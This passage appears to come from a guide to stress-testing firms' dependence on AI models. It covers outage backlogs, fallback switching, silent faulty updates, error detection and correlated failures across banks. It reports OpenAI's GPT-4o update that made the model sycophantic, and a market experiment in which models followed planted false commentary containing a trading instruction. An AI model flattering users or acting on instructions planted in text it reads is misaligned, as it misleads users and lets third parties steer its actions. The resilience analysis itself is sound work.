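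A provider's first report of a fix may also be wrong. TechRadar's *Claude was down* (2026) reports that on 15 April 2026 Anthropic issued a fix ten minutes after first confirming a problem, but its website was down again about half an hour later. Anthropic did not close the incident until 1:42 pm Eastern time, almost three hours after the first notice. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026) shows that the API, the connection that other companies' software uses, recovered before logins did. An insurer whose software called the model directly would have been working again well before one whose staff used the website.

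It helps if the insurer decides before a failure when it will switch models. For example, it could switch after two hours, or immediately if the cause is a legal order or a commercial dispute, and switch back only when the usual model has worked properly for half a day. It also needs to name someone who can make that decision at 10:21 pm on a Friday.

The next step is *failover*, or switching to the fallback. The insurer has to find every piece of software that calls the missing model, including tools it bought from other companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to check model names, aliases and routing rules, because a system may point to a model under another name. The software may also fail in different ways. The State of AI reported that running sessions failed on 12 June, while new requests quietly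 went to Opus 4.8, so an insurer that found no errors in its logs might still be settling claims with a weaker model. When Anthropic retired two older models on 15 June, on a schedule it had announced, requests to those models returned errors with no automatic replacement, according to Claude Marketplaces (2026).

Some claims will be half finished when the model stops. If it had approved a payment but not yet recorded it, a second model that restarts the claim could pay the customer twice. Staff need to check the half-finished claims before anyone restarts the queue.

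Meanwhile, the claims team keeps clearing its usual 1,000 claims a day. Managers spend Monday finding people in other departments who used to handle claims, and from Tuesday the enlarged team can clear 2,500 a day. The team should start with the customers who would suffer most from a delay, such as a family that can't live in its house, even if other claims arrived earlier.

### When the backlog reaches the limit

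On the first day, 6,000 claims arrive and staff clear 1,000, so 5,000 are left. From the second day, staff clear 2,500 a day, so the backlog grows by 3,500 a day. It stands at 8,500 after two days and reaches 10,000 after about 2.4 days.

Suppose the insurer has a fallback model that clears 3,000 claims a day from the second day. The model and the staff together clear 5,500 a day, so the backlog then grows by only 500 a day and reaches 10,000 at the end of day 11. Eleven days would be enough to outlast any of the technical outages described above, but after an 18-day loss the backlog would be 13,500.

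Let *a* be the number of cases that arrive each day and *B* the limit on unresolved cases. Staff clear *s*₁ cases on the first day. On each later day, staff clear *s*₂ and the fallback clears *f*. If the first day alone doesn't break the limit, the breach comes after 1 + (*B* − *a* + *s*₁) ÷ (*a* − *s*₂ − *f*) days, unless *s*₂ + *f* ≥ *a*, in which case the backlog stops growing and there is no breach.

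The result is very sensitive to *f* and to how soon the fallback starts:

| Fallback | Backlog reaches 10,000 | Backlog after 18 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | After 2.4 days | 64,500 |
| 1,500 a day from day two | After 3.5 days | 39,000 |
| 3,000 a day from day three | End of day 5 | 16,500 |
| 3,000 a day from day two | End of day 11 | 13,500 |
| 3,250 a day from day two | Not within 18 days | 9,250 |

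Starting the fallback one day late brings the breach forward by six days, because the insurer uses up 3,500 of its tolerance that day instead of 500. Processing 250 more claims a day, an improvement of about 8%, turns a fail into a pass. An insurer with only a rough estimate of its fallback's speed can't honestly report a pass or a fail.

The staff figure matters as much. If tired reviewers can manage only 2,000 a day, the backlog grows by 1,000 a day even with the fallback, and the breach comes at the end of day 6. Customers who get no answer may also submit their claims again. If resubmissions added 5% to daily arrivals from the second day, the breach would come early on day 8.

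Another problem with setting the limit as a number of claims is that the same backlog can do quite different amounts of harm, depending on how quickly the insurer clears it. If staff work through the queue in order, a customer who joins it behind 10,000 others waits four days when the insurer clears 2,500 claims a day, but less than two days when it clears 5,500. This is a good reason for the PRA's requirement that every tolerance include a measure of time.

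The disruption continues after the model returns. Suppose the model comes back after 18 days and can again settle at most 5,000 claims a day. If the extra staff return to their old jobs that morning, the insurer can clear 6,000 claims a day, the same number that arrive, so the backlog stays at 13,500. If they stay, the backlog falls by 1,500 a day. The insurer is back inside its tolerance after a little over two days and clears the backlog in nine. Running the fallback alongside the usual model would shorten that to three days. But if the model returned with a stricter filter, as Fable 5 did, and passed a tenth of its claims back to staff, clearing the backlog would take 13.5 days instead of nine. An insurer with no fallback would need 43 days.

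### Why a second model may not help

Even if the insurer has a contract with another provider, that provider's model may not be able to clear 3,000 claims on the second day. The insurer's engineers may have spent months adjusting their instructions to the first model. They know which policy terms it tends to overlook, and they have made it give each payout as a plain number that the payment software can read. Given the same instructions, a second model might add a note about the excess in that field, and the software would reject the claim or misread it. Confidence thresholds don't carry over either. If the insurer sends staff every claim on which the model is less than 80% confident, a second model that reports higher confidence without being more accurate will send them too few.

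Ticong adds that a switch can expose gaps in permissions, in staff training and in how the firm transfers context between systems. She suggests temporarily removing the main model from a workflow to see whether employees can finish the task without asking for new access or rebuilding their prompts. A later section covers live tests that measure the fallback's real capacity.

Legal and compliance checks also take time. Greenberg Traurig warned that before moving work to another model, a company may need to review its promises to customers, its restrictions on data, its validation procedures and the rules of its sector. An insurer that began these reviews on Monday morning would probably not finish them by Tuesday. But it could do most of them in advance, which would make the calculation's assumption of a one-day switch reasonable.

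The second provider may also lack capacity. Suppose one provider handles 60% of a market's requests and its rival handles the other 40%, with room for a fifth more than its normal load. If the larger provider fails, the rival can take on only 8 of the 60 percentage points, or about 13% of the displaced requests. The insurer's fallback might then process 1,500 claims a day, or none.

There is suggestive but weak evidence that users leaving a failed provider have overloaded others. On 16 June 2026, four days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, users of OpenAI's Codex saw a message for about three hours that the model was at capacity, according to IsDown's *Codex "Selected Model is at Capacity" Error* (2026). Only the timing connects the two events. On 3 September, OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour after Claude's and Grok's. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure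 rather than a productivity add-on* reported that some users suggested people leaving those services had overloaded ChatGPT. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but OpenAI blamed a routing error, which it said it had fixed after about half an hour, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

OpenAI's account of 20 April is better evidence that a surge could do this kind of damage. A brief fault exposed a lack of spare capacity in the system that authorises requests, and automatic retries then made the overload worse. Thousands of firms switching provider in the same hour would put a similar strain on a login system, so scenario designers have good reason to include such a surge.

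The failure that disables a provider may also disable its fallback. On 3 September, SpaceXAI traced Grok's failure to its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the unnamed companies that use its computers, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre whose chips SpaceXAI owns. Claude also had an outage on 3 September, but Anthropic attributed it only to an infrastructure issue, and nobody has confirmed a link. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI outages expose an enterprise resilience gap* concluded that the evidence supports overlapping outages rather than a common one. Even so, an insurer that uses Claude and keeps Grok as its fallback should find out whether both depend on SpaceXAI's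 data centres in Memphis.

The arrangement also means that an insurer could lose capacity because of a dispute between Anthropic and SpaceXAI, even though it has a contract with only one of them. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, has reserved the right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic, since Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm.

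Governments can restrict several providers at once. In late June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to partners that the US government had approved. The wider release followed in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. For a few days, most customers could get neither company's newest model, although both still sold older ones.

The best fallback therefore depends on the cause. In June, a firm could have moved to Opus 4.8 with the same supplier, contract and login, and probably few changes to its prompts. During April's login failures, that fallback would have been useless, and a rival's model would have been the better choice. An order covering every US provider could remove both, leaving the insurer with its staff, simpler software and any model it can run on its own computers. Simpler software may make up a small shortfall. If fixed rules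 could settle 250 of the simplest claims each day from the second day, on top of what the fallback model and the staff clear, the insurer would get through the 18 days with 9,250 claims waiting.

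## How can a test model a faulty update when the service still appears to work?

A faulty update can quietly degrade a service without taking it offline, so the test has to count wrong decisions instead of hours of downtime. The count depends on how quickly people notice the fault and stop it.

### What can change behind a working connection

A provider that retrains a model changes its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. The provider, or the maker of a product built on the model, can also rewrite the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each request. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the other, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and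 colleagues, 2025).

Even if the weights and the prompt stay the same, a bug in the software or hardware that runs the model can degrade some of its answers. A change to the safety filters can also alter its answers, as happened when Fable 5 returned.

A firm may also have to change models because the provider retires the old one. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a notice period of at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants. For preview models the notice can be as short as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI is due to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, exactly six months after announcing the shutdown.

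The replacement model will usually be better on average, but it can still fail some cases that the old model got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call these cases "negative flips". They compared successive versions of small open models, and average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points in the five updates they focused on. Yet on one set of coding problems, where the old versions had solved between 43 and 125 problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of those its predecessor had solved. Larger models may have fewer negative flips.

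Flips can make an error rate misleading. Suppose the payments bank from earlier sections makes 10,000 decisions a day on held payments and gets 200 of them, or 2%, wrong. An update that fixes 100 of those and breaks 100 others leaves the rate at 2%, but 100 customers a day who would have got the right answer now get the wrong one. The bank would see this only if it ran both versions on the same past payments and compared them case by case.

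### What fixing a version protects against

Customers can often request a model by a general name or an exact version. The general name points to a specific model. For example, requests for GPT-5.6 go to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. A firm that *pins* an exact version stays on it when the provider releases a successor, which gives the firm time to test the new version before switching.

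Pinning a model version doesn't stop the provider from retiring it, and the provider still controls the computers, the software that runs the model and the filters around it. A bank that gets its AI inside another company's product may not be able to pin a version at all.

Chauvin and colleagues studied how often models change without notice. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each a connection to one model at one provider. They recorded each model's probabilities for the first word of its answer and flagged any shift far outside the usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which any company can download and host, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. So a fixed version may be much more stable with some providers than with others.

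None of the providers contacted confirmed a change. Two declined to give details and two didn't reply. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*. They compared an endpoint's answers to fixed prompts over time. In December 2025 their system flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware provider after a machine failed.

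Single observations are much weaker evidence. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study of Claude models, reports that a database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 one day and failed one test the next. The paper suggests a silent infrastructure change as the cause, but a model's answers also vary by chance.

Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of their hourly monitoring check at 14 cents a year per endpoint, at GPT-4.1's prices. The check works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, which 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large gateway did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output. These tools detect that something has changed, but the bank still has to find out whether its decisions have got worse.

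### Documented cases

A scenario for a faulty update needs to specify four points in time. *Onset* is when the fault begins, and *detection* is when somebody recognises it. *Containment* is when the fault stops causing extra wrong decisions, and *repair* is when the firm has corrected the ones it already made. Providers have published enough information to set the first three, at least roughly.

| Fault | Onset | Containment | Duration | Who was exposed |
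| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | About 29 April | About 5 days | Potentially everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
| Bug affecting Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 days | "A small percentage" of requests |
| Bug affecting Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 | 26 August 2025 | 5 September | 10 days | Some requests |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days | Users who kept the default |
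| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 days | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Claude Code: limits on answer length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 days | Users of three models; share not published |

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked useful. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

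OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but it did not publish how many had used the faulty version.

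User approval helped cause this fault and then hide it. A bank that monitored its model mainly through staff satisfaction could make the same mistake, since reviewers may prefer a model that agrees with them. OpenAI also expected the update's effect to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so its customers had no particular reason to look for a change.

The Claude faults of August and September 2025 came from bugs, and Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, credits detailed user reports with helping to identify and isolate the bugs, which suggests that the company's own monitoring had not been enough. Anthropic rolled out a fix for each bug and later published a postmortem covering three issues. Willison (2025) noted that the company had already reported faults that affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1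 for 56.5 hours.

In April 2026 Anthropic traced a new round of complaints to three changes in the software around its models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that Anthropic first lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its programming tool, to make it faster. Later, a bug made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. The third change was a new instruction in the system prompt that told the model to keep its answers short, which made its coding worse. Companies that called the models directly through the API were not affected by any of the three changes.

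The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests, and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. Weeks of testing had also shown no harm from the new instruction. Anthropic found the damage only when it ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company reversed the two deliberate changes, fixed the bug, and promised broader tests and more gradual releases.

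User complaints don't always lead to one clear fault, however. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's Codex team investigated reports that its coding tool had got worse, although its main product metrics showed no immediate sign of this. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no single large cause but several small ones, including slightly worse results on some older hardware and a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A firm in that position might never learn exactly when its own decisions started to get worse.

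### Counting the wrong decisions

The basic formula is:

extra wrong decisions = decisions per day × rise in the error rate × days from onset to containment

Suppose an update raises the payments bank's error rate from 2% to 5%. At 10,000 decisions a day, the bank would make 300 more wrong decisions daily. A rise of three percentage points is plausible because one short instruction in Claude Code caused a drop of about that size on an evaluation, though coding tests are weak evidence about payments.

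To estimate how long detection takes, suppose staff recheck a random 200 decisions at the end of each day and raise an alarm if they find 10 or more errors. They would normally expect four errors, and after the update they would expect ten. If each decision has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the number of errors in the sample follows a binomial distribution. The chance of finding at least 10 is:

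P(alarm) = 1 − Σ C(200, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(200 − *k*), summed from *k* = 0 to 9

The formula gives a 54.5% chance of an alarm each day. Detection therefore takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.545, or about 1.8 days, and by then the bank has made about 550 extra wrong decisions. At the normal error rate of 2%, the same formula gives a 0.75% chance of an alarm each day, or one false alarm every 134 days on average.

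A severe scenario should assume slower detection than average, though. There is a 9% chance that staff will still have missed the fault after three days, and a 4% chance after four. A bad but believable scenario could assume that they find it at the end of day four, with 1,200 extra errors.

The size of the daily sample makes a big difference:

| Decisions checked a day | Errors that trigger an alarm | Daily chance of detection | Average days to detect | Extra errors by then | One false alarm every |
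| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 16 | 85% | 1.2 | 350 | 131 days |
| 200 | 10 | 55% | 1.8 | 550 | 134 days |
| 100 | 6 | 38% | 2.6 | 780 | 65 days |
| 50 | 3 | 46% | 2.2 | 650 | 13 days |
| 50 | 4 | 24% | 4.2 | 1,250 | 56 days |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 9.7 | 2,900 | 312 days |

With 50 checks a day, the bank has to choose between frequent false alarms and slow detection. It can do somewhat better by pooling four days of checks and raising an alarm at 10 errors. It will then detect the fault after 7.3 days on average, assuming the fault starts at the beginning of a four-day block, and get a false alarm about once in 535 days. Both figures are better than those in the last row of the table.

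A smaller fault can do more damage than a larger one. Suppose a bug affects 1% of the bank's requests, like the "small percentage" Anthropic described, and half of those decisions go wrong. The overall error rate rises only to about 2.5%. A daily check of 200 then has a 3% chance of raising the alarm, so detection takes about 35 days on average. By then the bank has made almost 1,700 extra errors, three times as many as with the larger fault.

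A more targeted sample could help. If all 100 affected payments a day involve unusually long customer records, staff who check 20 payments with such records can expect to find about 10 errors on the first day, instead of fewer than one. If the bug affects requests at random, targeting won't help, and the bank needs a larger sample or a warning from the provider.

These calculations also assume that checkers recognise every error. If they miss one in five, they see an error rate of 4% instead of 5%, and the daily chance of an alarm falls from 55% to 28%. Detection then takes 3.6 days on average, and the extra errors nearly double to about 1,070. Even a perfect checker can't recognise some errors at once, because a fraud may come to light only when the victim complains weeks later. The bank can measure its checkers' accuracy by mixing known errors into their sample, a simple form of the fault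 injection that a later section covers.

### Containment and repair

After the alarm, the bank has to decide whether to keep using the model while it looks for a remedy. If restoring the old version takes a day, as it did for OpenAI, and the bank keeps using the faulty one in the meantime, the number of extra errors rises by 300, from 550 to 850.

The bank could instead switch the model off at once. As in an outage, payments would then start to breach the bank's 24-hour limit at hour 40. The bank would avoid a breach if restoration took one day, but not if it took two. Switching off after a false alarm would also be disruptive, so the bank might first check another 400 decisions and switch the model off only if it found at least 16 errors. This check would confirm a real fault of this size 85% of the time and reduce false shutdowns to about one every 48 years.

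A bank may be unable to go back to the old version if the provider has retired it. Going back can also cause new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which tested models that judge search results, found that reverting a successful upgrade can break substantially more cases than the upgrade did. A bank that has used the new version for months should therefore test the old one again before relying on it.

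Repair takes the longest. In the 2.8 days before containment, the bank makes about 28,300 decisions, and about 1,400 of them are wrong. It doesn't know which ones, so it has to recheck them all. With the model's help, reviewers can clear 2,000 more payments a day than arrive, so rechecking takes two weeks. If the bank can't establish when the fault began, each extra day of decisions it has to recheck adds five days of work.

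If the same fault lasted 30 days, like the longer of the 2025 Claude bugs in the table, the bank would make 9,000 extra errors and have 300,000 decisions to recheck. At 2,000 a day, rechecking them would take 150 days. The bank would have to prioritise, perhaps starting with large payments to new recipients, and bring in more staff. It can still release a payment it wrongly refused, but it may not be able to recover money it sent to a fraudster. Recording the model version and prompt behind every decision would at least narrow the search.

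### Can firms switch off a faulty model?

There is little good evidence on how to model a faulty update when the service still appears to work. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance software and services to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals. Asked where their institution was least prepared for an AI incident, 38% chose reporting a failure to regulators and 34% chose "kill-switch" protocols for shutting a model down.

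The headline of Crosman's (2026) report in American Banker, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, overstates the result. The 72% combines people who chose either answer, and a bank can be least prepared in one area and still have some arrangements there. The vendor's own wording is inconsistent, as its press release describes the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols weren't in place, while Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) refers to "weakest preparedness". The survey shows that many bankers worry about stopping a model, but not how many banks couldn't stop one.

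*Banks are scaling AI. They aren’t governing it fast enough* (2026), a survey of 950 business executives by the consultancy Grant Thornton, similarly reported that banks were more likely than any other industry to describe their AI controls as untested. Grant Thornton, like Wolters Kluwer, has a commercial interest in the problem. Neither firm measured how long a bank takes to stop a model after an alarm, which matters most for this scenario.

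Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*, argue that a kill switch needs a named person with the authority to use it, agreed triggers and a tested fallback. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, but their argument doesn't depend on the company's survey. If managers know that payments will breach the limit 40 hours after they switch the model off, they may hesitate, and each day of delay adds another 300 wrong decisions.

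Duffus and May also point out that a vendor often holds the power to stop the model. If the bank's model is part of a fraud-screening product, the bank may be unable to turn it off without also turning off the screening. The bank should check whether its contract lets it demand a shutdown or a return to the previous version. During a test, it should time how long the vendor takes to respond, including on a Friday night.

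## How can a test represent many firms going wrong together?

The designer of a sector-wide scenario must decide why firms fail together, because the cause determines who is affected and which fallbacks still work. If many firms share a model that fails, they suffer a *common-cause failure*. Firms that use different models can still make mistakes on the same cases, which is *correlated error*. Firms can also worsen a failure by all responding in the same way, and AI agents can copy bad behaviour from one another.

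| Mechanism | Example at ten banks | What the designer has to set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common-cause failure | All ten lose the same model at 9 am | Which banks use the model, and for what |
| Correlated error | One new scam gets past several different models | How often the models are wrong on the same payments |
| Similar responses | All ten move to the same second provider | The provider's spare capacity and who gets it |
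| Influence between agents | One agent skips a check and others copy it | Which agents can see one another's work |

### When firms share one model

Suppose ten firms each have a 1% chance a year of a serious AI failure. (The numbers are invented.) If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more firms fail in the same year is:

P = Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(10 − *k*), summed from *k* = 5 to 10

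This comes to about 1 in 40 million, which nobody would call plausible.

Now suppose half of each firm's risk comes from one model that all ten share. Each firm still has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, but the shared model has a 0.5% chance of failing and causing all ten firms to fail together. That would happen once in 200 years on average, and it is about 200,000 times as likely as five or more firms failing independently.

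No firm could detect this from its own records, because its own risk hasn't changed. The sector's records might even look better. The chance that at least one firm fails in a given year drops from 9.6% to 5.4%, since many of the failures now happen together.

Whether the firms share any risk matters more than exactly how much they share. If the shared model accounted for only 1% of each firm's risk, the chance of all ten failing together would still be 1 in 10,000 a year. A designer can therefore justify the scenario by showing that the firms depend on the same model, even without a good estimate of how often that model fails.

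The example assumes that a shared failure affects every firm. If four of the ten firms have pinned an older version of the model, a faulty update would affect only the other six, although a provider-wide outage would affect all ten.

### When different models make the same mistakes

To measure correlated error, researchers give two models the same cases and record a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. The correlation between the two lists is ρ (rho). It is 0 if the models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always wrong on the same cases. For a group of *N* decision-makers, ρ is the average over all pairs, and the effective number of independent decision-makers is:

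*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from averaging the decision-makers' errors. If each error has variance σ², the average has variance σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) ÷ *N*. The effective number is the number of independent decision-makers whose average error would have the same variance. It can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, so when ρ is 0.5, even a thousand models are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

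*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, June 2026) applied this to prediction markets, where traders bet on an answer and the price reflects the crowd's estimate. It tested four small open models on questions with two possible answers. Copies of the same model had an average ρ of 0.679, which made ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. For pairs of different models, ρ was 0.396, which made ten agents equivalent to about 2.2. Markets of 5 to 40 copies of one model got 66% to 70% of answers right, no better than the 70% that a single copy got working alone.

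Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to the training stage that adjusts a model towards preferred answers. In one family of models, ρ rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after this stage. But their questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which may inflate ρ. Banks also mostly buy much larger models than those tested. A test designer could use 0.4 and 0.7 as illustrative values of ρ, but not as estimates for fraud decisions.

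*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence that different models share errors. It uses answers from two public leaderboards, one hosted by the company Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions) and the other Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face data, against about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Helm, the figures were 60% and 33%. The researchers also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job, and found correlated errors when they compared the ratings with human ones.

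Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. So if every bank buys the best model it can find, the banks may end up with similar blind spots. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't show how often that happens, so a designer can't use it as ρ in the formula above.

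A newer study supports the finding about accuracy but casts doubt on using the provider's name as a guide. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that could be explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and found that the remaining behavior was more alike among more capable models. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, but with only 21 pairs of models, the study could easily have missed an effect.

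Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose models that are less likely to fail in the same way. They measured how well pairs of answers from different models compressed together, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. This partly predicted which of 38 models would share wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen to be different gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. The gain is modest, perhaps because today's models don't differ much. The study did not test agents.

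### Turning a correlation into a scenario

A sector test needs the chance that several banks go wrong at once, which the correlation ρ alone doesn't determine. Suppose a new scam has a 10% chance of fooling each of ten banks' models. The beta-binomial distribution is one standard way to add correlation. It assumes that some scams are harder to spot than others, and draws each scam's chance of fooling a model from a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 × (1 ÷ ρ − 1) and 0.9 × (1 ÷ ρ − 1).

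| ρ | Effective number of banks | Scam fools five or more | Scam fools all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0.16% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.9% | 0.04% |
| 0.396 (different models) | 2.2 | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.679 (same model) | 1.4 | 10.0% | 3.4% |

In every row, a scam fools one bank on average, but correlation concentrates the damage in fewer, worse scams. Moving from one shared model to several different ones makes it much less likely that a scam fools all ten banks, but hardly changes the chance that it fools at least five. Criminals would also reuse scams that worked, so the sector would see the bad cases at far higher rates than these percentages.

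Correlated errors can also shut honest customers out. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers that each shortlisted the top quarter of applicants. With 20 different models, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. If employers had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for any job, so not every exclusion was necessarily an error. A sector scenario for banks could count customers who can't make a payment from any of their accounts. No bank could identify them from its own refusals alone.

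*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically that if a group is missing from the data that several models share, all the models may reject its members, however accurate the models are overall. Retraining each model with fresh randomness won't solve this, because the shared data still leaves out the group.

### Do models really agree too much?

Models may get the same questions wrong because those questions are hard. Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right. Both are always right on the easy half, and on the hard half each is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. Their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.25, even though neither model has influenced the other and they share no special weakness.

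Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make this objection to earlier studies, including *Correlated Errors*, which Garg also co-wrote. They reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives every question its own difficulty. Much of the excess agreement on Helm disappeared, and some reversed. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement.

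The result also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the models no longer seemed unusually alike, because the researchers had no others with which to identify questions that were hard only for OpenAI's. The correlation returned as they added models from other companies. On the more varied Hugging Face data, models clustered by developer and family, and the researchers concluded that some real monoculture remained. They advise analysts to justify their baseline and check whether other reasonable baselines give the same result.

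The objection matters less for estimating a scenario's severity than for choosing a remedy. If ten banks all release the same fraudulent payment, customers lose the same amount whether the models share a flaw or the fraud was very hard to spot, so a designer should use the unadjusted correlation to estimate losses. The adjusted correlation is more useful for choosing a remedy. A different model may catch errors that come from a shared flaw, but it probably won't help with cases that are hard for every model. For those, the bank may need better data or a phone call to the customer.

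*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examines whether people who work with the models pick up their errors. It first compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation arises because the measure subtracts the same outcome from each forecast. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias.

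Spiro then looked at 179 questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, the models had no detectable influence (p = 0.36). The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models. A bank reviewer who sees a model's draft before every decision is in a very different position, so the bank should measure how often its own reviewers accept wrong drafts and use that rate in the scenario.

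### When firms respond alike

Suppose ten banks like the payments bank from earlier sections lose their model at the same time. Each plans to switch to the same second provider, which can supply replacement drafts for only three of them. Assume switching takes no time.

If one bank tests alone, its reviewers get all their drafts and can clear 12,000 payments a day, more than the 10,000 that arrive, so no queue forms. If the provider divides its spare capacity equally among ten banks, each gets drafts only 30% of the time and clears 6,400 payments a day. The banks then breach their 24-hour tolerance after about 67 hours, so they would stay within it during a 48-hour outage but not a nine-day one.

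A bank can keep up with arrivals if it has drafts three-quarters of the time, so the same spare capacity could keep four banks going indefinitely. If all ten banks share it equally, they all eventually fail. A sector scenario therefore needs a rule for who gets the capacity, which could depend on contracts, price or who asks first.

In financial markets, firms could respond alike by buying or selling the same assets. Ross and colleagues simulated a market with one asset, whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As language models replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, claiming that the signal of true value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of the random traders.

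The commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily the models follow text they read. It is therefore a useful basis for a scenario in which someone plants false news that many firms' agents read. It is much weaker evidence of how far prices would fall, because real markets have many assets, borrowed money and limits on trading.

Other experiments give mixed results. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), Federal Reserve researchers found that language-model agents herded less than people did, but another study found that models copied analysts' ratings. None of the studies the survey reviewed had applied measures of herding to live trading by agents. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found that algorithms that learned by trial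 and error coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run. Language models had such runs less often, but their behaviour was more varied and harder to predict. Firms with different models may also behave alike if they use the same instructions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a stress test in which shared prompts concentrated agents' actions.

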